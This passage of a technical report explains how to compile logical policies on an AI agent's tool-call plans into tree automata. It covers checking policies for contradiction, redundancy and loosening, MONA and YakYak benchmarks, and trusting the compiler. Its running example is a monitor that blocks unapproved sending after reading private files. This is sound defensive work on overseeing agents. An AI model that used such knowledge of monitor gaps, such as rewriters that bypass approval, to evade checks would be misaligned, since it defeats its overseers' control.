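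This means that the automaton can't reject for good as soon as it reaches 111. Many run-time monitors can, because nothing later can undo a forbidden sequence of actions that an agent has already carried out. But a bottom-up automaton reaches the contents of an `ask` before the `ask` itself, so a checker that stopped at the first 111 would wrongly reject `ask(read; send)`. Acceptance depends only on the state at the root. The `ask` also leaves the first bit unchanged, because an approved `read` is still a `read`. In `ask(read; send); send`, the `ask` gets state 100, the second `send` gets 010, and the root gets 111.

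A smaller deterministic automaton would have to give at least two of the five example plans the same state. It would then accept both or reject both when they are put in the same place in a larger tree, since a subtree affects the states above it only through its own state. The following table rules this out. In its last two columns, the example plan replaces □ as a whole subtree.

| Plan in place of □ | □ alone | seq(□, send) | seq(read, □) |
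|---|---|---|---|
| `skip` | accept | accept | accept |
| `read` | accept | reject | accept |
| `send` | accept | accept | reject |
| `send; read` | accept | reject | reject |
| `read; send` | reject | reject | reject |

No two rows are identical, so no two states can be merged. Comon and colleagues prove the general result behind this argument, that every regular tree language has a unique smallest deterministic automaton.

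Five states are the minimum for an automaton that must handle every tree with the five labels. One of the trees in the table, seq(read, seq(send, read)), is never produced by the toy grammar, which doesn't allow a `seq` as the right child of another `seq`. On the trees the grammar does produce, state 110 never occurs at a right child, and everywhere else it behaves like state 100. Four states would therefore be enough for a checker that runs only on the output of the toy language's parser.

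### Why deterministic automata cannot start at the root

An automaton can also work from the root down. It starts at the root in a fixed state, and its rules assign states to each node's children based on the node's label and state. It accepts if every leaf has a label that its state permits. Nondeterministic automata are equally expressive in both directions, because reversing the rules of a bottom-up automaton gives a top-down one that accepts the same trees. Deterministic top-down automata, however, are strictly weaker, as Comon and colleagues show.

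Deterministic top-down automata cannot express the running constraint. Suppose one accepts `read; skip` and `skip; send`, which both meet the constraint. Both trees have `seq` at the root, so the automaton assigns the same state p to the left child and the same state q to the right child in each. It must then accept `read` from p, because it accepts the first tree, and `send` from q, because it accepts the second. It therefore also accepts `read; send`, which violates the constraint.

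The problem is that the result for one branch cannot depend on the contents of another, but "after" relates two branches. A bottom-up automaton can combine information from both branches at the node where they meet.

### From an automaton to a formula

Conversely, every finite tree automaton with states q₁,…,qₖ has an equivalent formula. The formula begins with ∃Y₁…∃Yₖ, where Yᵢ is the set of nodes that have state qᵢ in a run. The rest of the formula requires that these sets describe an accepting run. Every node must belong to exactly one set, and the root must belong to the set of an accepting state. Each node's label, its state and the states of its children must also match one of the automaton's rules. There are finitely many rules, so the formula can list them all and join them with "or".

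If the automaton accepts a tree, it has an accepting run on that tree, and letting Yᵢ be the set of nodes with state qᵢ in that run makes the formula true. Conversely, if the formula is true, there are sets Yᵢ that assign each node exactly one state, satisfy the transition rules and put an accepting state at the root. These sets describe an accepting run, so the automaton accepts the tree. The argument does not require the automaton to be deterministic.

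Translated literally, the automaton for the running constraint would need five set variables and a case for each of its 33 rules. Since its states are combinations of three bits, three set variables are enough:

```
∃R∃S∃V( ∀x(root(x) → ¬(x ∈ V))
  ∧ ∀x(x ∈ R ↔ (read(x) ∨ ∃y(child(x,y) ∧ y ∈ R)))
  ∧ ∀x(x ∈ S ↔ (send(x) ∨ (seq(x) ∧ ∃y(child(x,y) ∧ y ∈ S))))
  ∧ ∀x(x ∈ V ↔ (seq(x) ∧ ( ∃y(child(x,y) ∧ y ∈ V)
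                          ∨ ∃y∃z(left(x,y) ∧ right(x,z) ∧ y ∈ R ∧ z ∈ S) ))) )
```

R contains the nodes whose first bit is 1, S those whose second bit is 1, and V those whose third bit is 1. The formula is equivalent to the original constraint on every tree with the five labels, but it uses neither `above` nor `before`. The earlier formula for approval conditions has the same form, with a single set that contains the nodes in state T.

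Every weak MSO formula on finite trees is equivalent to one in which existential quantifiers over sets come first and all later quantifiers range over nodes. Compiling the formula into an automaton and translating the automaton back produces such an equivalent. More complicated patterns of set quantifiers, such as a "for all sets" inside a "there is a set", can make a constraint shorter or easier to read, but they don't add expressive power.

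The converse also lets engineers write one constraint as a formula and another directly as a table of states and rules, and a compiler can combine the two with the product construction. Engineers can stop looking for a formula if checking a constraint from the leaves up would require unlimited memory at a node, because no formula of weak MSO expresses such a constraint.

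## Questions about a constraint that an automaton can settle for all possible outputs

A compiled constraint is an automaton, a finite table of states and rules, and a few standard algorithms can answer questions about every tree it allows. The four basic problems are to decide whether an automaton accepts a given tree (membership), whether it accepts no tree at all (emptiness), whether a second automaton accepts every tree that the first accepts (inclusion), and whether two automata accept exactly the same trees (equivalence). The complexity bounds given below exclude compiling the formulas into automata, which may take far more computation.

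### Membership and emptiness

A program can check a tree against a deterministic automaton in time proportional to the size of the tree plus the size of the automaton. For a nondeterministic automaton, it can use the subset construction but build only the sets of states that arise in that tree. Comon and colleagues bound the time this takes by the size of the tree times the size of the automaton.

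An automaton accepts some tree exactly when at least one accepting state is reachable, meaning that some tree leads to it. To find the reachable states, a program first marks every state that a leaf can have. It then repeatedly finds rules whose left-hand states are all marked and marks their right-hand states, stopping when there are no new states to mark. With suitable data structures, the search takes time linear in the size of the automaton.

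The same search also finds a witness if the program records which rule first marked each state. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the toy grammar allows any plan that violates the running constraint. The five-state automaton for the constraint rejects only in state 111, so making 111 the only accepting state gives an automaton for the violations. The engineer combines it with a small automaton for the grammar, which has no rule for a `seq` whose right child is another `seq`. The leaves `read` and `send` have states 100 and 010. In the next round the rule seq(100, 010) → 111 applies, and the grammar permits this `seq` because its right child is a leaf. Tracing the recorded rules back to the leaves gives seq(read, send), the plan `read; send`.

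Each round builds trees one level taller, so this method finds a witness of the smallest possible height, which never exceeds the number of states. The witness can still have very many nodes. For example, if each state's rule uses the previous state twice, the number of nodes roughly doubles with each level. A program can save memory by storing each repeated subtree only once.

The witness proves that the grammar permits a violation, but it doesn't show how often a model would write one. The check doesn't use the model's weights, so it would return the same tree whether the rate were one response in ten or one in a billion. Estimating the rate takes a method like that of Wadhwa and colleagues. But the engineer doesn't have to repeat the check when a new model replaces the old one.

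### Inclusion and equivalence

Let L(A) be the set of trees that an automaton A accepts. To check whether L(A) ⊆ L(B), a program can complement B, form the product with A and test whether the product accepts any tree. Any such tree is a counterexample, because A accepts it and B rejects it. A program can test equivalence by checking inclusion in both directions, or by minimising two deterministic automata and checking whether the results are the same up to renaming of states.

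The cost of checking inclusion, meaning that automaton B accepts every tree that automaton A accepts, depends mostly on B. *Efficient Inclusion Checking for Deterministic Tree Automata and XML Schemas* (Champavère, Gilleron and colleagues, 2009) gives an algorithm that takes time proportional to |A| · |B| whenever B is deterministic, even if A is not. The textbook method first has to complete B by adding a rule for every missing combination of a label and child states. On binary trees this can raise the cost to |A| · |Σ| · |B|², where |Σ| is the number of labels. Champavère and colleagues consider automata of size 500 and 100 labels realistic for XML schemas. At that size, ignoring constant factors, the textbook method takes up to 12.5 billion steps and their algorithm takes 250,000.

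Their algorithm avoids the completion. It first removes the states of A that cannot occur in an accepting run, then searches for pairs (p, q) of states that A and B can reach on the same tree. Inclusion fails if A has a rule for some leaf and B has none, if A can continue from the states reached so far and B cannot, or if p is accepting and q is not in some pair.

If B is nondeterministic, the program must apply the subset construction before complementing it. Comon and colleagues show that inclusion and equivalence are EXPTIME-complete in this case. An algorithm can solve them in exponential time, and every problem solvable in exponential time reduces to them, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for either.

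Software can often avoid building most of the sets, although the worst case remains exponential. *An Efficient Finite Tree Automata Library* (2012) and *Simulations and Antichains for Efficient Handling of Finite Automata* (2017) both describe a search for pairs (p, S), where p is a state that A can reach on some tree and S is the set of all states that B can reach on that tree. If p is accepting and S contains no accepting state, the inclusion fails. When two pairs have the same p and one set contains the other, the program can discard the pair with the larger set, because any surrounding tree that leads from that pair to a counterexample also leads from the other pair to one.

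An engineer who works from formulas can usually avoid the problem because a compiler can produce a deterministic automaton, as it did for the running constraint. The exponential work then happens during compilation.

### Translating questions about a policy

In the table below, G is the set of plans that the grammar allows, and each other letter stands for the set of trees that meet a rule or a policy.

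| Question about the policy | Question for the automata |
|---|---|
| Does the grammar allow a plan that violates C? | Does G contain a tree outside C? |
| Do rules C and D contradict each other? | Is G ∩ C ∩ D empty? |
| Is rule C redundant, given the other rules R? | Is G ∩ R included in C? |
| Did an edit from P to P′ loosen the policy? | Does G ∩ P′ contain a tree outside P? |
| Does policy P forbid every useful plan? | Is G ∩ P ∩ U empty, where U is the set of useful plans? |

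If an engineer leaves out G, a check may return a witness that no parser would ever build.

Consider a stricter rule than the running constraint, *every send must lie inside an ask*. Its automaton needs two states, `open` for a subtree that contains a `send` with no `ask` above it and `safe` for all others:

```
send → open      read → safe      skip → safe      ask(q) → safe
seq(p,q) → safe if p and q are both safe, otherwise open
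```

The stricter rule's automaton accepts only in state `safe`. To check that the stricter rule implies the running constraint, a program runs both automata side by side. The leaves give the pairs (safe, 000), (safe, 100) and (open, 010). The `seq` rules add (open, 110) and (open, 111), and then no rule produces a new pair. A counterexample would be a plan that reaches (safe, 111), where the stricter rule accepts and the running constraint rejects. No plan reaches that pair, so the implication holds for every plan, however long. If a policy contains both rules, the running constraint is redundant.

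The converse is false. A counterexample is any plan that combines `open` with a state other than 111, and the one-node plan `send` is one because it has the pair (open, 010). If a company replaced the stricter rule with the running constraint, its agent could email outsiders without approval as long as it had not opened a private file first. The company may want that, but someone can now decide by looking at a concrete plan.

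Suppose another department wants the agent to open a sales file and email a summary without disturbing the user. Its rule is that every plan must contain an unapproved `send` after a `read`. The four-state automaton from the compilation of the running constraint, with states `none`, `x`, `y` and `xy`, accepts exactly these plans. Running it beside the five-state automaton gives 12 reachable pairs. The accepting state `xy` occurs in only one of them, paired with the rejecting state 111. There is therefore no tree that both automata accept, so the rules contradict each other. The contradiction is obvious here because one rule is the negation of the other, but it would be harder to see if different people had written the rules in different terms.

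Checking rules two at a time isn't enough. Suppose a company keeps the running constraint, bans `ask` from overnight plans because nobody is awake to answer, and counts a plan as useful only if it contains a `send` after a `read`. Any two of these conditions are compatible:

| Conditions | A plan that meets both |
|---|---|
| Running constraint, no `ask` | `skip` |
| Running constraint, useful | `read; ask(send)` |
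| No `ask`, useful | `read; send` |

To discover that no plan meets all three rules, the program needs the product of all the automata, and its size can multiply with each rule. Ten automata with five states each could give up to 9,765,625 combinations, though often far fewer are reachable. Comon and colleagues show that deciding whether a list of automata have a tree in common is EXPTIME-complete, even if every automaton is deterministic. For a fixed number of rules, the check takes polynomial time.

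A policy might also allow a few useful plans and still be far too strict. Comon and colleagues give polynomial-time tests for whether an automaton accepts finitely many trees and whether it accepts exactly one. If G ∩ P ∩ U is finite or contains exactly one tree, the engineer has reason to review the policy. But the engineer has to define U, and no algorithm on automata can determine whether a rule such as the running constraint is the right one.

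Recent systems for AI agents check for some of the same faults in other ways. *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into checks on tool calls, screens candidate rules for contradictions and other defects before using them. In *VEPA* (2026), a language model proposes changes to an agent's policy, and the system evaluates them partly by replaying past cases. Replay can show that a change breaks a past case, but an inclusion check also covers plans that no agent has written yet. *Tether* (2026) tries either to prove that no sequence of actions, of any length, reaches a specified bad state under a policy, using a machine-checked proof written by a language model, or to find a counterexample within a search budget. It can fail to do either, whereas the corresponding check on tree automata always reaches one of the two outcomes, given enough time and memory.

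### Inclusion on real JSON schemas

The best evidence that people can use such comparisons on realistic tree constraints comes from JSON Schema, the standard language for describing the structure of JSON documents. In *JSON Schema Inclusion through Refutational Normalization*, Baazizi, Ghelli and colleagues (2026) present a program that tests whether every document valid under one schema is also valid under another. It combines the first schema with the negation of the second, then either shows that no document satisfies both or returns one that does. The problem is EXPTIME-complete, and they note that a schema corresponds to an alternating tree automaton, which can impose several conditions on the same subtree at once. The program supports the older versions of JSON Schema except for `uniqueItems`, which requires all elements of an array to differ and which MSO cannot express.

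Earlier programs either applied a limited set of rules, which was fast but left some true inclusions unproved, or searched exhaustively and often ran out of time. The new program arranges the exhaustive search to settle easy cases as quickly as the rules would. On 1,056 comparisons between successive versions of published schemas, with a limit of ten minutes each, it succeeded in 99.7% of cases, compared with 86.9% for the older exhaustive program and 83.8% for the rule-based one. Its median time was four milliseconds.

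The success rate was lower on complicated inputs. It was between 88% and 93% on three collections restricted to tests larger than 25 kilobytes, and 66% on schemas that join five or more alternatives or conditions in one place, although the older programs solved at most 7% of these schemas. Rules for agents may well combine many conditions in this way. The comparisons also concern the format of data more than the order of actions, so they are weak evidence of how large the automata for safety rules would be.

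Inclusion checks can also find bugs in working software. Baazizi and colleagues report that the rule-based program found 38 real bugs in Lale, an IBM framework for automated machine learning.

### When software rewrites the tree

An application may change a model's plan before any tool receives it, for instance by filling in defaults, merging steps or translating the plan into another format. The changed plan may violate a constraint that the original met. The typechecking problem is to decide whether a transformation turns every tree in one regular tree language into a tree in another. The name comes from research on XML, where regular tree languages serve as document types.

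Suppose the application has no way to hold a step back while it waits for an answer. It therefore replaces each `ask(p)` with `ask(skip); p`, which shows the user a question and then runs p regardless. To find the plans that this breaks, a program can pull the constraint back through the transformation. It takes the five-state automaton and replaces the rule for `ask` with the result of running the old automaton on the replacement text. The part `ask(skip)` has state 000, and joining it to a plan in state (r, s, t) leaves those three bits unchanged. The new rule is therefore

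```
ask(r,s,t) → (r,s,t)
```

where the old rule cleared the second and third bits. With this rule, the automaton reads the model's original plan and computes the state of the rewritten one. On `read; ask(send)` the old automaton ends in 100, which is accepting, while the new one ends in 111. The plan is a witness that the rewriting is unsafe. Comon and colleagues prove that the method works for every transformation that replaces each label with a fixed template, including templates that copy parts of the tree.

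Engelfriet's *The time complexity of typechecking tree-walking tree transducers* gives the general procedure. A program complements the constraint on outputs, builds an automaton for the inputs that have at least one output in the complement, intersects it with the automaton for permitted inputs, and tests whether the intersection is empty.

Working forward from the permitted inputs can fail when a transformation copies. For example, a wrapper that runs every plan twice, so that failed steps get a second chance, turns a plan p into seq(p, p). No tree automaton accepts exactly these outputs. A deterministic automaton has finitely many states, so it assigns the same state to two different plans p and p′, and if it accepts seq(p, p) it also accepts seq(p, p′). *Logics for XML* gives this kind of non-regular output as the reason that forward inference is incomplete.

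Pulling the constraint back works here. If p has state (r, s, t), then seq(p, p) has the third bit t ∨ (r ∧ s), so the rewritten plan violates the constraint exactly when p is in state 110 or 111. Plans in state 110 pass the original check. The smallest is `send; read`, and when it runs twice, the second `send` comes after the first `read`. The company can keep the wrapper if it checks the model's plans with the pulled-back constraint, which accepts only the states 000, 100 and 010.

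The same approach covers much more elaborate rewriting. *Typechecking for XML Transformers* (Milo, Suciu and Vianu, 2000) proves that typechecking is decidable for k-pebble tree transducers. Such a machine has finitely many states and a reading head that moves along the edges of the input tree. It writes the output from the root down, and after writing a node it splits into one copy of itself for each of that node's children. It can mark input nodes with up to k pebbles, but it must pick up the most recently placed pebble first. Without that restriction, typechecking would be undecidable.

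Engelfriet and Maneth (2003), in *A comparison of pebble tree transducers with macro tree transducers*, showed that a chain of k + 1 machines without pebbles can simulate one machine with k pebbles. They also showed that chains of macro tree transducers, which process a tree recursively and pass partial results along as parameters, have the same power as chains of pebble machines. A program can therefore translate a constraint on a chain's output into a constraint on its input, one machine at a time. Maneth, Berlea and colleagues (2004), in *XML Type Checking with Macro Tree Transducers*, used such chains for a transformation language that selects nodes with MSO formulas and has named procedures. The language covers essentially all the features of XSLT, which is widely used for transforming XML.

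The running time rises steeply with the number of steps in the chain. Engelfriet's algorithm typechecks a machine without pebbles in double exponential time, and one with k pebbles in (k + 2)-fold exponential time. If k may vary, the problem is non-elementary, so no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the running time. If the output constraint is already a complete deterministic automaton, the time drops by one exponential, to single exponential for a machine without pebbles. *XML Navigation and Transformation by Tree-Walking Automata and Transducers* (2018) extends the result to machines that also have an unlimited supply of "invisible" pebbles, which adds one more exponential.

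These are worst cases, but as of 2008, according to *Logics for XML*, nobody had shown that transducer-based methods were useful in practice. *Towards Practical Typechecking for Macro Tree Transducers* represented the pulled-back constraint as an alternating automaton to try to reduce the computation needed.

All these results require the transformation to be in a restricted form, so they don't cover a rewriter in ordinary Python unless an engineer can re-express it as a transducer. *Forward and Backward Application of Symbolic Tree Transducers* (2012) loosens the restrictions somewhat by extending the backward construction to labels from an infinite set, provided that a program can decide whether at least one label meets a given condition.

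*Type-Checking for Pattern-Based Tree Transformations* (Aiswarya, Mhaskar and Praveen, 2026) allows a variable to occur twice in a pattern, as in a rule that merges `p; p` into `p`. This rule applies only where the two subtrees are identical, so the inputs it can change do not form a regular tree language. Typechecking is still decidable, in triple exponential time for infinite families of patterns, and is EXPTIME-complete for a single pair of patterns. Under the running constraint, the merge leaves the first two bits of the subtree's state unchanged and can only change the third from 1 to 0, which never turns an accepted plan into a rejected one.

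## How large the automata become, and what existing tools manage

The running constraint compiled into an automaton with five states, as did Morawietz and Cornell's formula for c-command. Other formulas of similar length produce automata too large for any computer to store, and no algorithm can prevent this in general. The sizes that matter in practice are those for rules people want to write, and most of the evidence about them comes from MONA, a compiler that researchers in Aarhus began developing in 1994.

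### Why alternating quantifiers stack exponentials

The growth comes from the subset construction, which can turn an automaton with k states into one with 2ᵏ. Consider flat plans, in which semicolons join `read`, `send` and `skip` steps, and the formula "some step x is a `read` with exactly nine steps after it". The toy grammar nests plans to the left, so a bottom-up automaton processes the steps in order. While the tree still carries the mark for x, eleven useful states are enough: one for "no x yet" and ten for zero to nine steps since x. Once the compiler erases the mark, a deterministic automaton must track which of the last ten steps were `read`. This takes at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, because for any two different patterns there is some number of further steps after which the automaton must accept one plan and reject the other.

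A longer formula can repeat this growth, because the compiler needs a deterministic automaton before each negation and every "for all" contains two negations. Several quantifiers of the same kind in a row need only one subset construction, but each change between "there is" and "for all" can cost another exponential. Starting from three states, the limits are:

| Subset constructions | Largest possible number of states |
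|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 2³ = 8 |
| 2 | 2⁸ = 256 |
| 3 | 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits |

Real automata often stay far below these limits. The last subset construction for the running constraint produced only five of 16 possible sets.

### Lower bounds that no algorithm can beat

Meyer (1973), in *Weak Monadic Second Order Theory of Successor is not Elementary-Recursive*, proved that some formulas are this hard for every method, including those that don't use automata. He considered sentences about natural numbers and finite sets of them, with only two basic relations, x = y + 1 and x ∈ X. Deciding which of these sentences are true takes non-elementary time, meaning time that outgrows every tower of exponentials of fixed height. The proof relies on no unproved assumptions. The result also applies to trees, since a string is a tree without branching. Vorobyov (1998), in *The most nonelementary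 theory*, describes the best known lower and upper bounds for this theory as towers of twos whose height grows linearly with the length of the sentence.

First-order formulas, which have no set variables, are still non-elementary in the worst case if they can use an order relation. Stockmeyer, in *The Complexity of Decision Problems in Automata Theory and Logic*, proved a similar lower bound for deciding whether a star-free expression describes the empty set. Star-free expressions describe sets of strings using union, concatenation and complement but no repetition. Klarlund and Møller (2001), in *MONA Version 1.4 User Manual*, show how to turn them into formulas. A stretch of text matches "E followed by F" if some position splits it into a part matching E and a part matching F, so concatenation needs only a quantifier over positions. Complement becomes negation. The resulting formulas are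 about as long as the expressions, so the lower bound applies to them too.

An engineer who only wants to check one finished plan could try to skip compilation. With `above` as a basic relation, the running constraint has three node variables, and a program can try all 125,000 assignments in a plan with 50 nodes. But a single set variable has 2⁵⁰ possible values in the same plan. Frick and Grohe (2004) proved a general limit in *The complexity of first-order and monadic second-order logic revisited*. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can check an MSO formula φ on a string of length n in time f(|φ|) · p(n), where p is a polynomial and f grows no faster than some fixed-height tower of exponentials. The result also holds for trees. Neither this theorem nor Meyer's relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP used in many other hardness results.

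Klarlund, Møller and Schwartzbach (2000) point out in *MONA Implementation Secrets* that a formula can be non-elementarily shorter than any automaton or regular expression for the same set. This makes the logic concise but also computationally demanding. The paper sees MONA's niche as structures that are too complicated to describe by other means but small enough to compute.

### How MONA keeps the automata manageable

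MONA follows the standard construction but uses several techniques to make it more efficient. The first attempt to use it for analysing programs with pointers took four hours, and six years later the same analysis took a couple of seconds.

MONA's most important technique is storing transitions in binary decision diagrams instead of ordinary tables. Labels have one bit per free variable, so 20 free variables give about a million labels, and an ordinary transition table would need a column for each one. A binary decision diagram is a graph that tests one bit at a time, merges identical parts and skips any bit that makes no difference. The automaton for X ⊆ Y, for example, tests only the bits for X and Y, however many other variables there are. For one hardware benchmark that MONA finished in 13.2 seconds, Klarlund and colleagues calculated that ordinary tables would have needed about 2.8 ×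 10²¹ entries over the whole run.

The size of a decision diagram depends on the order in which it tests the bits. Klarlund and Møller give a formula requiring that Pᵢ = Qᵢ for each i from 1 to 5. The diagrams have 17 nodes if the program declares the variables pair by pair, and 95 if it declares all the P's before the Q's. As pairs are added, the number of nodes grows linearly with the first order and exponentially with the second. MONA tests variables in the order they are declared, so a poor order can make compilation much slower.

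MONA also reduces an automaton to its smallest equivalent after every product and every erased variable. This often takes more than half the running time, but when Klarlund and colleagues did this only at the end, or only after erasing variables, none of their twelve benchmarks could run on their machine.

A bottom-up tree automaton has no information about where a subtree sits in the whole tree, so its states have to cover every possible position. Guided tree automata, which Biehl, Klarlund and Rauhe (1997) study in *Algorithms for Guided Tree Automata*, supply some of this information. A simple automaton called the guide first runs from the root down, ignoring the labels, and assigns each position to a group with its own set of states. Klarlund and Møller give the example of a constraint that requires five nodes labelled *a* on one branch and seven labelled *b* on another. An ordinary automaton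 has to track every combination of the two counts, which takes about 6 · 8 = 48 states. If *a* can occur only in the left half of the tree and *b* only in the right, a guide can separate the counts, and about 6 + 8 = 14 states are enough.

The benchmark closest to a policy for structured outputs combines a grammar for all of HTML 3.0 with ten constraints written for YakYak. Klarlund and colleagues timed it on a 296 MHz machine with individual techniques switched off or weakened:

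| Version of MONA | Time |
|---|---|
| All techniques on | 137.1 s |
| Minimising only after products | 290.6 s |
| No simplification of formulas before compiling | 542.7 s |
| No guide | 584.0 s |
| Compiling repeated subformulas separately | could not run |
| Minimising only at the end | could not run |

Another of their benchmarks, which Morawietz supplied, encodes part of a linguistic theory. It took 136 seconds and 518 MB of memory, and the work revealed mistakes in the original formalisation.

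### YakYak: compiled constraints in a working parser

YakYak is the closest working precedent for checking a model's plans with compiled formulas. It extends Yacc, a widely used program that turns a grammar into a parser. The user adds constraints to the grammar file, YakYak compiles them with MONA, and the resulting parser reports an error if a text violates one. The user can also attach a formula to a single grammar rule and have the program act on whether the formula is true. An agent could use this to ask for confirmation instead of rejecting the plan.

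In YakYak's notation, the running constraint would be short:

```
%constraint all x:step[1]. all y:step[2].
   (ex z:plan[2]. z.1<=x && z.3<=y) => (ex a:step[4]. a<y)
```

Here `step[1]` is a node that uses the first rule for `step`, which is `read`, while `step[2]` is `send` and `step[4]` is `ask`. The sign `<` means "is an ancestor of". The parts before and after a semicolon are `z.1` and `z.3`, because the semicolon counts as the second symbol in its rule.

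To use MONA, YakYak has to encode parse trees as binary trees, and the choice of encoding greatly affects the size of the automata. A conventional encoding labels each binary node with a grammar rule and a position in that rule. The number of states an automaton needs to recognise correctly encoded trees is then about the size of the grammar, which Damgaard and colleagues define as the number of symbols in all its rules, counting repetitions. A tree automaton's transition table needs an entry for every pair of child states, so it grows with the square of the grammar's size. An earlier tool used this encoding and sometimes could not handle interesting grammars.

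YakYak instead uses a "shape encoding", which has no labels. The path through the binary tree identifies the grammar rule. The toy language has four rules for `step`, so two moves are enough to choose one: left-left for `read`, left-right for `send`, right-left for `skip` and right-right for `ask`. Below the end of that path, another small binary tree holds the parts of the chosen rule. A position has the same meaning in every parse tree that contains it, so a guide can determine that meaning from the root down and give each kind of position its own states. Damgaard and colleagues prove that the automaton for correctly encoded trees then grows only linearly with the grammar. For HTML 3.0 it has 2,159 states in 560 groups, an average of fewer than four per group.

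They compiled constraints for five grammars on a 266 MHz Pentium II. The last column gives the additional cost of ten constraints once the grammar's own automaton exists:

| Grammar | Size | Automaton for the grammar | Ten constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 18 | 1 s, 68 states | 5 s, 6 MB, 837 states |
| Small HTML subset | 19 | 1 s, 77 states | 10 s, 9 MB, 1,061 states |
| YakYak's own language | 185 | 4 s, 603 states | 54 s, 55 MB, 6,245 states |
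| Large Java subset | 310 | 7 s, 988 states | 160 s, 58 MB, 10,757 states |
| All of HTML 3.0 | 698 | 16 s, 2,159 states | 584 s, 171 MB, 26,974 states |

The 171 MB exceeded the machine's 128 MB of memory, so part of the 584 seconds may have been spent moving data to and from the disk. The time also depended heavily on the choice of constraint. For HTML 3.0, one constraint took 19 seconds and two took 134.

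Checking was much faster than compiling. On Java programs of 100 to 10,000 lines, parsing time grew linearly with program length, and each constraint added about 74 microseconds per line. At that rate, ten constraints on a 100-line plan would take 74 milliseconds on a 1990s computer. The size of an automaton had almost no effect on parsing time, because the parser only looks up the next state. YakYak also runs a separate automaton for each constraint, so the numbers of states don't multiply as they can when automata are combined. An engineer still needs the combined automaton to check whether the constraints contradict each other.

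The constraints were useful but simple. They included whether a static Java method refers to `this`, whether a `void` method returns a value, whether an HTML list contains headers, and whether a link's text is only the word "here". Each formula had at most a few quantifiers and no set variables. The measurements are therefore good evidence that rules like the running constraint are practical, but little evidence about rules with several alternating set quantifiers.

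### Newer solvers and recent uses of MONA

Researchers have since tried to avoid building whole automata. The 2019 procedure of Havlena and colleagues, which covers WS2S and its extension to k successors (WSkS), starts from the outermost part of a formula and constructs states only as needed. If the first half of an "and" is false, for instance, it skips the second half. It also discards redundant sets of states, as the antichain algorithms for inclusion do. Their prototype was much faster than MONA on some families of formulas.

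This approach suits questions about a policy, such as whether two rules contradict each other, because the program can stop as soon as it finds the answer. A run-time checker needs a complete automaton, so engineers may want a lazy solver while writing the policy and a compiler like MONA when they deploy it.

Libraries that work directly on tree automata are another option. VATA, which Lengál, Šimáček and Vojnar presented in 2012, uses the same antichain methods. It takes automata as input, so an engineer has to write the states and rules by hand or obtain them from another program.

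MONA is still in use. Coget and Lozes (2026), in *HistMSO*, use it to reason about consistency models, which specify what users of a database may see when several computers hold copies of the data. Their logic can express 39 of the 42 models in a published catalogue, and the other three depend on exact timing. The encoding requires a fixed number of processes and a finite set of values. The same restriction forces an engineer to replace most strings in a tool call with a single label. Coget and Lozes prove that their translation is correct but leave benchmarking to future work.

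Elad and Shoham (2026), in *Decidability Results for Fragments of First-Order Logic via a Symbolic Model Property*, made MONA available from Python as part of a prototype for finding infinite counterexamples. Python is the usual language for building AI agents, so these bindings could save an engineer some work. But the bindings, like the work of Coget and Lozes, cover the logic of strings, so neither provides new evidence about how MONA performs on trees.

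### What remains unmeasured for AI agents

No one appears to have published compilation times for weak MSO constraints on an AI agent's tool schemas. Grammar size is probably not the main obstacle. An agent with 50 tools and five parameters per tool would need roughly 300 grammar rules, compared with 368 for HTML 3.0, if the keys appear in a fixed order and each string gets a single label. Allowing the keys in any order or spelling out strings as chains of characters would require more rules.

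How well the formulas compile is more uncertain. We don't know how compilation time changes as a policy grows from ten rules to a hundred, how much set variables add to it, or how often a realistic rule fails to compile. The fast comparisons of JSON schemas by Baazizi and colleagues are not evidence on these questions, because their program starts from schemas and never compiles a logical formula.

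A failure to compile would at least be visible before deployment. Compilation happens once for each version of a policy, and an engineer can set a time limit and rewrite any rule that exceeds it.

### Trusting the compiler

A compiler bug could produce an automaton that accepts plans the formula forbids, and every check that uses the automaton would then accept them too. MONA is a heavily optimised program in C and C++, and it relies on the user to make sure some conditions hold. For example, a MONA program can restrict a variable, such as by requiring one set to lie inside another. Klarlund and Møller warn that MONA calculates correctly only if such restrictions are satisfiable, which MONA does not check.

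Some decision procedures for strings have machine-checked proofs of correctness. Traytel and Nipkow (*Verified Decision Procedures for MSO on Words Based on Derivatives of Regular Expressions*, 2013) translate formulas into an extended form of regular expressions and compare those instead of automata. They proved in Isabelle, a program for writing and checking proofs, that the procedure always terminates with the right answer. Isabelle can also generate executable code from the verified definitions.

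No verified compiler for weak MSO on trees appears to have been published, but verified components are available separately. Lammich's *Tree Automata* (2009) is an Isabelle library with verified code for membership, union, intersection and emptiness, including witness construction. *Regular Tree Relations* (2021), by Lochmann, Felgenhauer and colleagues, adds proofs of many closure properties, also with executable code. A verified compiler would have to combine such operations with the encoding of variables as bits.

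Checking the fast compiler's results is easier than verifying the compiler itself. *Certifying Proofs in the First-Order Theory of Rewriting* (Mitterwallner, Lochmann and colleagues, 2021) does this for a related logic, which describes systems that transform trees step by step and is also decided using tree automata. The solver, FORT-h, records its reasoning in a certificate, and a separate program, FORTify, checks it with code generated from Isabelle proofs. A bug in FORT-h can therefore lead FORTify to reject a certificate, but not to accept a wrong answer. MONA produces no comparable certificates, although it can export its automata for other programs to read.

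If a tool can export its automaton, an engineer can compile the same formula with a second, independently written compiler and test whether the two automata are equivalent. This test can miss a bug that both compilers share.

A simpler test compares the automaton with a direct evaluation of the formula on every small tree. The toy language's five labels allow 243 trees with at most three levels and 59,295 with at most four, few enough for a program to try them all. This would catch the mistake of copying the definition of `closed` into WS2S without restricting it to the plan, because the faulty automaton accepts `ask(read); send`, which has only three levels and violates the constraint. The test can miss errors that appear only in taller trees, such as a mistake in a rule that limits nesting to five levels. For an automaton as small as the running constraint's, the engineer can rule out such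 errors with a short hand proof that each of its rules preserves the stated meanings of the three bits.

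## Enforcing a tree constraint while the model is writing

Even a correct automaton can reject a bad plan only after the model has finished it. Constrained decoding stops the model from writing the plan in the first place. Let L be the set of permitted texts and x the text so far. The decoder computes the set of tokens

c(x) = { v : xvy ∈ L for some text y }

and sets the probability of every other token to zero before sampling. It allows the end token only if x itself is in L. If L contains any text at all, what the model has written is therefore always a completable prefix, one that some continuation turns into a text in L.

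A compiled weak MSO constraint does not give c(x) directly, because an unfinished text has no tree for its automaton to read. To get c(x), an engineer can build a context-free grammar that generates exactly the permitted texts.

### A grammar for exactly the permitted plans

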